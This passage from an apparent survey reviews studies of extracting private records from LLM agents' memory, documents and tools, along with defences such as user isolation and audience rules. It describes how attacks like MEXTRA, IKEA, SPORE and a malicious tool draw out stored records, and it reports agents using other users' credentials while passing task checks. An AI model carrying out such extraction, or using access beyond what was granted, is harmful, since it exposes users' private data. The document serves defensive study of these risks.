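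In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately on newer models. They ran six published attacks with 200 queries each, and divided the number of different passages leaked by the most that 200 queries could have retrieved. The result was close to the share of that maximum the queries retrieved, multiplied by the share of queries that triggered a leak. In one test on GPT-5.1 with the Enron emails, these rates were 47.3% and 77.5%. Their product is 36.7%, and the measured leakage was 36.8%.

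The second rate depended heavily on the model. One attack obtained 88.3% of the maximum from Gemini-3-flash on the Enron emails but 6.8% from DeepSeek-V3. Another reached 64.4% on DeepSeek-V3 but 3.3% on GPT-5.1. A developer who sees one attack fail therefore learns little about whether others would succeed.

Across the 14 models in the study, those that followed instructions better tended to leak more. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it when the instruction comes from the user and the documents contain no contrary instruction. A model does not learn that a document is private just from being trained on the instruction hierarchy.

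### Extraction with harmless questions

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, used only ordinary questions, without the instruction to copy. Their program, IKEA, starts from the general subject of the store and sends questions about related topics. It avoids topics that drew a refusal or an irrelevant answer, and moves from useful answers to neighbouring topics it has not yet covered.

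The researchers protected an assistant that answered medical questions with three defences: a check for bad intent, a keyword filter and an added defensive instruction. Three earlier attacks recovered nothing, but IKEA still got a useful answer to 92% of its questions. Its extraction efficiency was 0.88, measured as the number of different documents extracted divided by the number of queries times the number of documents retrieved per query.

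Wang, Qu and colleagues also write that IKEA extracts over 91% of text chunks, but this seems to be another efficiency figure rather than the share of the whole store. They sent 256 queries. If the assistant passed four documents to the model each time, as in their follow-up tests, an efficiency of 0.88 means IKEA extracted about 900 of roughly 112,000 documents, or less than 1%.

The extracted text also preserved the documents' meaning better than their wording, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.69 by embedding and 0.27 by a measure of shared wording. The researchers then built a substitute assistant from the text IKEA had extracted about the Pokémon games. This substitute answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 3% or less for substitutes built from two of the earlier attacks. That is useful to someone copying the assistant, but the original scored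 above 90% in another of their tests.

Other groups got weaker results with IKEA. In *LeakDojo*, it reached between 7% and 30% of the maximum on Gemini-3-flash and GPT-5.1, partly because that study looked for shared wording and IKEA mostly draws out paraphrases. Qi and colleagues measured how many of the retrieved documents were new, which does not depend on the wording of the answers. IKEA scored 24.5% and DGEA scored 60.9%, whereas Wang, Qu and colleagues had found DGEA much less efficient than IKEA, so the ranking evidently depends on the set-up.

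Qi and colleagues confirmed that IKEA's questions got past a filter that blocked most other attacks. The strongest of the four defences they tested was a minimum similarity score for retrieval, which works because many attack queries don't closely resemble anything in the store. A strict minimum stopped nearly all the attacks, including IKEA, but also kept the assistant from finding documents that ordinary users needed.

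A paraphrase matters more when it comes from memory than from a document store. Acme wants its agent to explain the returns policy, so a customer who learns the policy through ordinary questions has mostly used the product as intended. But the agent has no reason to tell one customer about another customer's toaster. An accurate paraphrase of a medical question may harm the person concerned as much as the original would.

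### A healthcare agent and a shopping agent

Wang, He and colleagues tested MEXTRA, their memory extraction attack, on two existing agents. EHRAgent writes and runs code to help clinicians search electronic health records. RAP, which they used in a simulated online shop, searches for products and clicks on them. Both ran on GPT-4o and had 200 records in memory, made from queries in a public hospital database and a public shopping dataset. The attacker knew what each agent was for but not how its memory worked.

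Each attack query had two parts. The first identified the retrieved user queries as the text to return, and the second specified a form of output the agent could produce. The first part was necessary because an agent's context also contains long descriptions of its task, tools and databases, so a vague request to repeat everything often misses the retrieved queries. The second part adapted the request to how the agent normally works. GPT-4 wrote 30 such queries for each agent.

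The table shows the results, along with those for queries that left out the form of the output.

| Agent and query design | Different records retrieved | Stored queries extracted | Attack queries that revealed all k records | Attack queries that revealed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, full design | 55 | 50 | 83% | 83% |
| Healthcare, no output form | 43 | 36 | 70% | 70% |
| Shopping, full design | 27 | 26 | 87% | 90% |
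| Shopping, no output form | 20 | 6 | 17% | 70% |

The output form mattered far more for the shopping agent, which works by acting on web pages. The healthcare agent could often answer the simpler request because its code can return text.

The study measures efficiency in the same way as the tests of IKEA. The healthcare agent retrieves four records at a time, so 30 queries could have revealed 120:

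50 / (30 × 4) = 0.42

The shopping agent retrieves three records at a time, so the attack's efficiency, meaning how well the attacker used the queries, is 26 / (30 × 3) = 0.29. The attacks extracted 25% and 13% of the 200 stored records, with the lower figure for the shopping agent.

The models resisted very little, with the healthcare agent disclosing 50 of the 55 records it retrieved and the shopping agent 26 of 27. The attack was limited because its queries kept retrieving the same records. If each query had retrieved records at random, 30 queries would have reached about 91 records in the healthcare agent and 73 in the shopping agent. A defence that made these models refuse half the time would have helped, but the attacker could also have gained a lot by varying the queries more.

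### What affects the number of records extracted

The healthcare agent normally compares queries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The shopping agent compares the queries' embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Wang, He and colleagues tested both measures on both agents and varied the number of stored records. The table shows how many stored queries 30 attack queries extracted, with the share of the memory in brackets.

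| Agent | Similarity function | 50 records | 200 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Edit distance | 31 (62%) | 50 (25%) | 59 (12%) |
| Healthcare | Cosine similarity | 14 (28%) | 20 (10%) | 24 (5%) |
| Shopping | Edit distance | 23 (46%) | 46 (23%) | 63 (13%) |
| Shopping | Cosine similarity | 18 (36%) | 26 (13%) | 34 (7%) |

Retrieval by edit distance leaked more at every size, probably because rewording a request can change its characters and length a lot while barely changing its meaning. Thirty versions of one request may so be far apart by edit distance but close together as embeddings. The choice of embedding model had a smaller effect, with no consistent pattern across the two agents.

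Wang, He and colleagues conclude that a larger memory carries a higher risk, since the attack extracted more records from it. But the share of records extracted fell steeply. In the healthcare agent that retrieved records by edit distance, an average record's chance of being extracted dropped from 62% to 12% as the memory grew. This is partly because the attacker's 30 queries could reveal at most 120 records, however many the agent stored. The total matters most to a company that has to answer for the breach, while individual users have more reason to care about the chance that their own records leak.

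The number of records extracted also kept rising as the researchers increased k, the number retrieved at once, from 1 to 5. Once k reached 4, the shopping agent had trouble returning all the retrieved records, so more of them stayed hidden. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues had earlier raised k from 1 to 4 on document stores and found little increase in leakage, mainly because the models copied parts of one document and left out the rest. Stored queries are much shorter than emails, which may make a full set easier to reproduce.

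With k set to 1, the healthcare agent sometimes disclosed example queries that its developers had written into the system prompt. The researchers could recognise these because they had the real records. An attacker without them might have mistaken an invented example for a real patient's case.

The attack worked better with more queries and when the attacker knew the agent's similarity function. The number of records extracted kept growing, with no clear slowdown, as the number of queries rose from 10 to 50. At 50 queries, agents using edit distance had leaked more than 30% of their stored queries, and agents using cosine similarity more than 10%. An attacker who knew the function could vary the queries in the way it measures. With cosine similarity, 50 such queries retrieved 84 different records from the shopping agent instead of 35, though many of the extra records did not appear in the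 output. The study assumes that an attacker could work out the function by using the agent, but does not test this.

The differences between models were less informative. On the shopping agent, the attack extracted 26 stored queries with GPT-4o, 23 with GPT-4 and 17 with Llama 3 70B. But Llama completed only 8% of ordinary shopping tasks, compared with about 40% for the other two, so it may have leaked less because it performed poorly as an agent.

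### One memory for all users

MEXTRA worked because all users shared one store, which Wang, He and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study. Their agents did not separate users or sessions, so one user's query could retrieve another user's records. They expected separation to reduce the harm. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Isolated but Exposed* that user-level isolation blocks attacks of this kind, and they find such isolation in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

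The 25% and 13% therefore estimate what could happen in a product that pools its users' records, not how much a stranger could extract from a typical assistant. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a later study of synthetic users, which also traced disclosures between users to pooling.

Some developers may pool records on purpose. Acme's staff or a hospital's clinicians might want their agent to remember a solution that a colleague found last week. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) examines memory that several users and agents share. To test its privacy, the researchers gave each synthetic user a set of private facts and put those facts in files that the agent might open during a task. They based the privacy labels on survey answers, so the same kind of fact could be private for one user but not for another, and a shared memory that applied one rule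 to everyone would get some cases wrong.

Wang, He and colleagues also kept the memory unchanged during the attack. A deployed agent might save some of the attack queries as new records. These would closely resemble the attacker's next query, so the agent could start retrieving them instead of other people's messages. This might slow the attack, but the study didn't test this effect.

### Memory, documents and tools in one framework

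*CIPL* (Huang, Hou and Meng, March 2026) treats memory as one of several hidden sources from which an agent can leak. In its framework, an agent selects private material from a source, such as a memory, a set of documents or the result of a tool call. The agent then adds the material to its context, acts on it and produces something that outsiders can observe, such as a written answer, a search or the inputs to a tool.

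The framework separates internal exposure, the material the agent selected, from external leakage, the part an attacker can recover. This distinction is useful for testing defences. If an agent selects 50 private records and reveals five, a better output filter might stop the five, but only a change to retrieval would keep the other 45 from entering the context.

Huang and colleagues ran 30 queries against each of four systems: MEXTRA's two memory agents, a small document assistant and a simulated tool. They used three newer models: MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and a DeepSeek model. Each memory agent stored 200 records and compared queries by edit distance.

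| Source | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare memory | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Shopping memory | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Documents | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Inputs sent to a tool | 28% | 14% | 100% |
| Results returned by a tool | 37% | 40% | 100% |

The table shows the percentage of queries that revealed at least one private item. The memory agents usually revealed everything they had retrieved. With two of the three models, the healthcare agent disclosed all 55 records it retrieved. The shopping agent disclosed all 57 of its retrieved records with all three models. That 57 is most fairly compared with the 46 that Wang, He and colleagues extracted when the shopping agent used edit distance, rather than the 26 they extracted with its normal setting.

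The healthcare agent also retrieved 55 records in the earlier study, which suggests that Huang and colleagues reused the same queries and records. If so, their results are good evidence that newer models also disclose what they retrieve, but not independent evidence of how much of an agent's memory an attacker can reach.

The document assistant often leaked part of what it had retrieved, but rarely all of it. With MiniMax-M2.5, 95% of queries revealed at least one item and 21% revealed the full set. With the other two models, no query revealed the full set.

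Comparisons between the sources are shaky because the document assistant and the tool each had only five private items. Thirty queries that each retrieve two items make 60 retrievals, but they can reveal at most five different items, so the highest possible efficiency is 5/60, or 0.083. The memory agents scored between 0.39 and 0.63, and that gap comes almost entirely from the size of the stores. The percentages in the table avoid this problem, but the sources also held different material and needed different requests. The claim that memory is the most vulnerable source is therefore plausible but not well established.

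There is better support for the framework's main practical point, that a developer has to check every route by which private material can become visible. Similarly, Quarkslab's testers found that their client's support assistant disclosed documents and tool results but never its system prompt.

Huang and colleagues also removed the explicit request for exact or raw output from their queries to the tool. Fewer than 1% of these queries revealed anything in five of the six combinations of model and route, and about 7% did in the sixth. The agents therefore rarely disclosed these items in ordinary work. This doesn't contradict the results with harmless questions, because ordinary answers didn't need to include this tool's private items.

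Retrieving more items did not always increase leakage. When the document assistant ran on MiniMax-M2.5 and retrieved four items instead of one, it began to fail with errors and leaked nothing, so an unreliable agent can look secure in a test like this.

### Personal details already in the context

Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *SPORE*, tested stronger models in April. They were concerned with personal assistants that run on a user's own device and see a lot of sensitive information. (Gao and colleagues gave the name SPORE to an unrelated attack in July, which works through a malicious tool.)

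Cui and colleagues describe their target as agent memory, but they placed a private item, such as a bank account number, a phone password or an address, directly in the context and tried to get the model to reveal it. No software searched a store, so in the notation above, their tests started after the agent had computed E(q, M). Their experiment can show how well a model protects a record once the agent has retrieved it, but not how many records an attacker could reach.

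Their attack gets the model to return the item in an altered form that seems less sensitive, and the attacker then works out what the original might have been. An attempt succeeds if the true item is among at most 20 candidates, which is a looser standard than exact recovery. Meeting it is still far better than chance for most items. For example, 20 random guesses at a four-digit phone password would succeed 0.2% of the time.

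The researchers used 560 test cases to compare their attack with MEXTRA and with a jailbreak that first shows the model 20 examples of the desired behaviour. The table gives the percentage of items recovered.

| Model | SPORE, first attempt | SPORE, within five | MEXTRA, within five | Jailbreak with examples, within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 80.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5% | 93.9% | 53.8% | 28.4% |
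| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 89.6% | 5.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.0% | 49.1% | 1.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.0% | 62.9% | 11.8% | 16.1% |

MEXTRA did much worse here than on the agents it was designed for. The newer models may be better at refusing, but the tests also differed in other ways. MEXTRA's queries depend partly on matching how an agent normally does its task, and these models had no such task. The private items were also easier to recognize as private, since a model has probably learned in training to protect a bank account number, but a stored request for a cheap lamp gives it little reason for caution. The 0% on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't show that the model would protect ordinary user records.

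The higher rates for SPORE show that a refusal to MEXTRA is weak evidence that a model will protect its stored memory. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted both older attacks completely but disclosed most of the items in altered form under SPORE. A detector based on an open OpenAI model rated the older attacks as more than 90% likely to be harmful and SPORE's requests as 11% likely. Similarly, in the earlier result with system prompts, the requested format strongly affected whether a model disclosed its instructions.

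A standard defence against prompt injection cut the SPORE attack's first-attempt success rate from 35.0% to 3.2% on Qwen3.6-Plus, but only from 69.5% to 66.3% on GPT-5.4. Cui and colleagues infer that models with better reasoning are more vulnerable to the attack. They tested the defence on three models from two companies, which is too few to separate the effect of reasoning ability from other differences between the models.

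It is also unclear how an attacker would send these requests. The threat model assumes the attacker can query the agent, but the person who normally queries an agent on a personal device is its user, who already knows the private information. An outsider would need another way in, such as an instruction planted in a web page that the assistant reads. The researchers think their method would adapt to such an attack, but they don't measure this in their main results.

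### Harm without a copied record

All these studies count an item as leaked when the attacker can recover it, but people can be harmed in other ways. The survey of long-term memory security describes MRM-MIA, a method that tests whether a chat agent's memory contains a record the attacker already has. The attacker learns no new text, but if the record is a question about an illness, confirming that a certain person's assistant has stored it could reveal a diagnosis.

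Sometimes no single record contains the secret. One of Acme's notes might give the delivery address for a customer's order, and another, from a different conversation, might mention that the building at that address is a women's refuge. Together, the notes make it fairly obvious where the customer is staying. An agent may state such a connection while doing an ordinary task that doesn't require it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests for this with 288 made-up cases and six memory systems, and finds that the risk depended less on which details the agent remembered than on how the memories linked them. Software that checks each record separately for sensitive content could miss the problem.

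An agent can also misuse a record without showing it to anyone. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines agents that keep several users' login details in one shared memory. The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and recorded whose account the agent used for each app call, with no attacker involved. Agents mostly misused another person's credential when the memory had none for the current user and contained a single one belonging to someone else, worded as if it were the current user's own. The misuse nearly disappeared when the current user's credential was also there.

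In 29 runs, the agent used another user's access token and passed the official check for completing the task. A filter on replies could easily miss this, because an agent can use a token without printing it.

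## Separating users' memories, and the routes that remain

Acme's agent needs its system prompt to answer anyone, so every customer who writes to it has a chance to extract that prompt. But to answer a man asking about a broken kettle, it needs only his order and perhaps his earlier complaints, not the note about another customer who returned a toaster. Acme's software can leave that note out before the model runs, and then no wording of his message can make the model repeat it. Developers call this user-level isolation, which means storing each user's memory so that no other user's query can retrieve it.

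### Filtering before the search

Isolation takes four steps, none of which relies on the model's judgement:

1. When a customer logs in, the application checks who they are and attaches a user identifier to the session.
2. When the agent saves a record, the software stores the identifier with it.
3. When a new message arrives, the software rules out every record with a different identifier.
4. It then runs the similarity search on the remaining records and puts the top k into the context.

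In the notation for memory extraction, the retrieved set E(q, M) becomes E(q, M_u), where M_u is the part of the memory M that belongs to user u. Whatever the query q,

E(q, M_u) ⊆ M_u

so an attacker who sends thousands of queries still collects only their own records. MEXTRA would give such an attacker nothing new.

The software should filter notes by customer before it searches them. AWS's *Best practices*, a guide to building agent memory on Amazon's cloud, recommends this order and gives a single database command that does both. Suppose Acme has 10,000 notes, four of them about this customer, and k is 3. If the software filters first, the agent gets the best three of the four. If it searches first, the three closest notes will probably all be about other customers' kettles, and filtering them out leaves the agent with nothing. Neither order leaks a record, but searching first can make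 the agent seem to have forgotten the customer.

Every function that reads the store has to apply the filter. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, part of the database company Neo4j's documentation, warns that some of the company's memory functions neither accept nor enforce a user identifier. One search function accepts a session identifier but doesn't use it to filter conversations. A developer who sees an identifier stored with each record could easily assume that the records are kept separate when they aren't.

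The identifier also has to be one that the application has authenticated, according to Neo4j's *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads*. If Acme's software took the identifier from a customer's message instead, the customer could get someone else's notes by giving that person's account number.

### What current products separate

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe memory as belonging to a single account. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, ChatGPT Business users can't transfer memories to a colleague, even in the same workspace. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that the owners of a company's Claude account can't view or edit an employee's memories. However, Anthropic includes memory entries in exports of conversation history, so someone with access to a company's exports may be able to read them.

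Claude and ChatGPT both let users read their own memory. Claude's settings list everything it remembers about the user, sorted by topic. ChatGPT shows a summary that may omit details, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says users can also ask the assistant what it remembers about them. An honest answer is not a breach, because the records are the user's own. A system prompt is different, because the developer may want to hide it from the user. A tester who gets an assistant to recite their own account's memory therefore hasn't learned whether users' memories are kept separate. A better test would be to plant a made-up fact in one account and try to retrieve it from another.

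Users may have less control over these records than they expect, because in both products, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory the assistant made from it.

Mem0, which sells memory software to developers, leaves more of the separation to them. According to Mem0's *Entity scoped memory*, developers tag each record with identifiers for the user, agent, app or session, and choose which identifiers to match when they search. A search that leaves out an identifier can return records with any value for it. If Acme searched by agent alone, it could get records from many customers.

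Mem0's default settings could also cause a less obvious leak. The software stores facts stated by the user under the user's identifier, but it stores facts stated by the assistant under the agent's identifier, with no user attached. If Acme's agent told a customer that a replacement toaster would go to her sister's address, Mem0 would store that fact under the agent. The documentation suggests retrieving both kinds of fact by searching for records that match either identifier. Going by that description, this search could bring the sister's address into the next customer's conversation. Acme could prevent this by giving the agent a separate identifier for each customer.

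### Memory that reaches outside tools

Isolation limits who can query a store, but not where an agent sends the records it retrieves. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a user's location or dietary preferences, to improve a web search for restaurants. When it does, the search service receives information that the user didn't type.

In July 2026, Gao and colleagues tested what a malicious tool could obtain from an agent with isolated memory. They assumed that the attacker distributes the tool through a public marketplace and can change its behavior after people connect it to their agents. The attacker never queries the memory store as another user, so the isolation works as intended.

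In simulations with an agent running on GPT-5-mini and a memory filled with medical conversations, the tool recovered 80.0% of the records when the number of uses was unlimited and 47.0% when users' requests triggered it 20 times. In another simulation, it recovered 76.5% after a single trigger followed by 200 routine requests, so a user who rarely needs a tool is not necessarily safe from it.

Gao and colleagues also tried the attack on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, using Mem0 for the memory and public data in place of real users' records. Across six configurations, the tool recovered between 29.5% and 67.5%. They write that most exceeded 50%, but only three of the six did. All these rates apply only to users who have already connected a malicious tool, and they don't measure how common such tools are.

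In the setting with unlimited triggers, the researchers tested two defences: a rule in the system prompt against sending out private data, and a second model that checked the tool's replies for hidden instructions. The table compares the new attack with three older ones that the researchers adapted to work through a tool, including MEXTRA and IKEA.

| Defence | Records recovered by the older attacks | Records recovered by the new attack |
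|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% to 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Second model checks tool replies | 3.0% to 10.0% | 54.0% |
| Rule in the system prompt | 1.5% to 3.0% | 32.5% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that defences written in ordinary language will remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt their wording. They recommend that platforms classify records by sensitivity and give each tool only the kinds it needs, but they report no test results for this design.

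Limits of this kind should keep a weather tool from collecting medical notes, even if it gets the model to try sending them. They would help less against a malicious tool for booking doctors' appointments, which legitimately needs some medical details. They are also hard to enforce once a record is in the context, because the model could reword a forbidden record and put it in a field that the tool is allowed to receive. It would be safer to keep such records out of the context while the tool is in use.

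These limits make the tool less useful. If a restaurant search can't receive a user's diet, it may suggest steakhouses to a vegetarian, who then has to mention the diet every time. Sharing a permitted detail can also reveal another, since a diet may indicate an illness or a religion.

Some products reduce the risk by storing less. By default, Claude doesn't save information on topics such as health, religion or politics, though users can change this setting. It never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even on request. Unsaved information can't leak from memory through a tool or any other route, but users have to repeat it whenever it's needed.

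### Subagents that inherit memory

A subagent needs some information from its parent agent to do its part of a task. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, distinguish subagents that inherit all of their parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. If m(a) is the parent's memory and σ(a, b) is the part that the parent selects for subagent b, the subagent's memory m(b) should satisfy:

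- m(b) ⊆ m(a) for full inheritance
- m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) for partial inheritance
- m(b) = ∅ for no inheritance

A study of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, showed that its subagents could inherit memory without restriction. The problem persisted with models from five other vendors, so changing the model would probably not fix it.

User-level isolation doesn't limit what a subagent inherits from its parent, because both work for the same user. The risk comes from the outside services the subagent contacts. Suppose Acme's agent creates a subagent to ask a courier about a missing parcel. The subagent needs only the parcel number and the delivery address. If it inherits the parent's entire memory, it also receives the customer's payment dispute and every other note, which a malicious courier tool could steal. Cai and colleagues also worry that inherited memory could carry an attacker's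 instructions, which is a different problem from disclosure.

One proposal is to give each subagent only the memory that its role requires. Someone then has to decide in advance what each role requires, and will sometimes get it wrong. For example, a subagent might arrange a delivery for Wednesday because it didn't receive the note that the customer is away until Thursday. It could ask its parent agent for more information, but that takes time and requires it to notice that something is missing.

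### Assistants with more than one audience

Filtering by user works less well when several people share an assistant. One such assistant is Anthropic's Claude Tag, in public beta, which answers questions in the workplace chat service Slack. It keeps notes by channel instead of by person, and anyone in a channel can read or change that channel's notes by asking. It can also save notes from public channels for the whole workspace, and it reads those notes in every channel, including private ones.

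Problems can arise when a channel's audience changes. If a public channel becomes private, any workspace notes that Claude saved from it stay shared until an owner deletes them. If a private channel becomes public, it keeps its own notes, so people who join later can presumably ask about what members discussed in private. Guests from outside the company are another risk, and Anthropic keeps Claude switched off by default in any channel that includes one.

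OpenAI took a simpler approach with group chats. According to *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the assistant never shares anyone's personal memory with the group. This keeps a user's allergy private, but the assistant won't consider it when helping the group choose a restaurant unless the user mentions it. OpenAI stopped letting people create new group chats on 9 July 2026, saying in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it wanted to simplify the product.

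A rule published in August 2026 allows an assistant to use more of its memory in groups. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, stores each record with its audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent learned it. Before the model runs, the software works out who can see the current conversation. If V is the set of current viewers and Aud(F) is the audience of a record F, the software may use F only when

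V ⊆ Aud(F)

The software uses a record only if everyone who can see the conversation was in the record's original audience. If it can't determine who is present, it uses only records marked as public.

Suppose Acme's owner, Dana, has a personal agent that also talks to Ben, a supplier, and Ana, an accountant. Dana and Ben agree on a discount in private, and all three later discuss a delivery date. The discount has the audience {Dana, Ben}, and the date has the audience {Dana, Ben, Ana}. When Dana and Ben talk again, the agent may use both records. When Ana joins them, it may use only the date. When Dana is alone, it may use everything. Removing people from a conversation never reduces the set of records the agent may use.

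Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, and no forbidden fact entered the context in any of them. Liu acknowledges that this was bound to happen if the software applied the rule correctly, so the test checks the programming and does not measure resistance to attack. The comparison system had no audience rule and included the forbidden facts by definition. The guarantee also assumes that the chat service correctly reports who is in the conversation.

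Liu accepts that the rule sometimes blocks harmless information. If Dana tells Ben and Ana about a price change in separate conversations, the agent has one record with the audience {Dana, Ben} and another with {Dana, Ana}. It can use neither when all three talk together, even though they all know about the change. The agent also couldn't use earlier group discussions with a new project member present, which is the opposite of the problem with newcomers in Slack. The software shows summaries about a person or company only to the owner, because a summary may combine facts from several audiences.

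In the test, the software admitted every record the rule allowed, but the test didn't measure how often the rule excludes useful records. The rule also doesn't limit outside tools when Dana is alone with the agent and every record is available to the model, as in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

### Visibility rules below the agent

Developers can also divide one user's memory among several agents. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (September 2026), Lum and Zhang proposed enforcing this division in a kernel, a layer of software beneath the agents. An agent can read a record only if it wrote the record or the record is labeled as readable by other agents. The kernel treats records with missing or malformed labels as private. Because the kernel performs the check, a faulty or compromised agent can't skip it.

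Lum and Zhang report no exposures of private records in 450 trials. The trials were ordinary requests for personal advice, such as what to focus on next, with every record set to private and nobody trying to break the rule, so the result shows that the rule worked in normal use. It does not suggest a true exposure rate below about 0.7%, as 450 independent attacks would have. Another check was slightly more informative because it included both shared and private types of record. Across 450 trials with sharing switched on, the kernel retrieved 1,798 records, and none were of the type that is private by default.

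The study also gives a rough idea of how privacy affects personalisation. In trials with GPT-4o, a judge scored how well the assistant used the user's profile, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.69 with sharing and 1.05 when every record was private. Lum and Zhang attribute the difference to how the kernel handles identity and the order in which agents save and read records. But the private version also stopped the assistant from reading what the other agents had written, which would have been enough to push the score close to the minimum. The comparison therefore shows that an assistant can't personalise its answers without information, but not how much a moderate privacy rule would reduce its usefulness.

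This rule separates agents, but separating users still depends on the kernel identifying the user behind each request. During development, Lum and Zhang found that using an agent's identifier in place of the user's mixed up users' data when trials ran at the same time. Their finished system first looks for an identifier attached to the request. If there is none, it tries the most recent session, then a list of previous users, and finally the agent's identifier.

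Those fallbacks could be risky for a business like Acme. If two customers were chatting at once and one request arrived without an identifier, the most recent session might belong to the other customer. The system would then apply the visibility rule correctly, but to the wrong person's records. Lum and Zhang did not test whether a hostile agent could cause such a mistake. A more cautious system would retrieve nothing when the identifier was missing, though its answers would occasionally ignore the customer's history.

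Software can also confuse the people described in a user's memory. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) examines how personal memory goes wrong before the model answers, and notes that a fact about one person can enter the prompt for a message to someone else with the same name. If Dana also has an employee called Ben, who is on sick leave, an email to Ben the supplier might mention the illness. The paper's identity rules only affect which records rank highest, so a product that must prevent such disclosures needs a separate rule when it assembles the context. The product could ask Dana which Ben she means, though she might find frequent questions tiresome.

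### Labels on single records

All these rules are hard to apply to summaries, because an agent may combine several records into a new one with no obvious owner or audience. In *ClawMMU*, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose labelling every piece of memory with who produced it, which tasks may use it, what it came from and what actions it can justify. Software computes a summary's label from the labels of its sources. The summary may be used only where all its sources may be used, and it has no more authority than the least trusted of them.

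Applying the same principle to audiences would let the agent keep its summaries but could make them hard to use. Suppose it summarises three notes with the audiences {Dana, Ben, Ana}, {Dana, Ben} and {Dana, Ana}. Only Dana belongs to all three, so the agent could use the summary only when talking to Dana alone. Summaries of fewer notes would be usable more often, but the agent would have more of them to store and search.

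Hu and colleagues have not yet built the system, and they don't promise that it will keep information confidential. Its main purpose is to stop untrusted text from triggering actions. If a web page supplied a bank account number, for instance, the system would block payments to that account unless the user approved them. It would not necessarily stop an agent from putting a user's home address into a search query. The main drawback would be interruptions for approval, and they plan to measure how often these happen. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, also propose labels that stay attached to individual memories, as part of a larger operating system for agents.

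### Whether models share the right facts

An agent that keeps each user's memory completely separate can still reveal too much to the wrong person when it writes on a user's behalf. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests for this with invented users. It draws on contextual integrity, the idea that a fact can be appropriate to share in one setting but not in another. For example, a patient expects a doctor to know about an illness but may not want a landlord to.

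The benchmark gives a model a user's stored facts and a task that involves another person or organisation. According to *PairPref* (2026), it labels facts as necessary or inappropriate to disclose for each task, so a fact's label can differ between tasks. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives applying for a bank loan and writing to a landlord as example tasks, and describes medical history as inappropriate to disclose in the loan application.

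CIMemories measures both how often a model discloses inappropriate facts and how many of the necessary ones it includes. Either measure alone would be misleading. Suppose a letter to a landlord needs two of a user's ten stored facts, and the other eight are inappropriate to share. A model that includes none of the ten discloses nothing it shouldn't but writes a useless letter, while a model that includes all ten covers what the landlord needs but also discloses the eight private facts.

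Models often don't make this distinction well. *BenchPreS* (2026) summarises the main finding of CIMemories as a tendency to recall sensitive information even when it is irrelevant to the task. *Privacy Collapse* used CIMemories to test models that had received extra training to be helpful, and found that they became worse at telling necessary facts from inappropriate ones. One model brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that trains a model to make better use of customers' histories should therefore check whether the model also starts to overshare.

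An audience check would help only if the software treated the recipient as a viewer. When a user is alone with the agent drafting a letter to a landlord, all of the user's records are available, and the landlord reads the result later. Limiting the agent to what the landlord already knows would prevent oversharing, but it would also exclude new facts that the letter is supposed to convey.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the benchmark's memories make sense only alongside others, such as a later note that refers to someone by a pronoun. Much of the released data has no labels, which makes results hard to reproduce. The labels also can't suit every user, since one tenant may want to tell a landlord about a disability in order to request a ramp, while another may prefer not to mention it.
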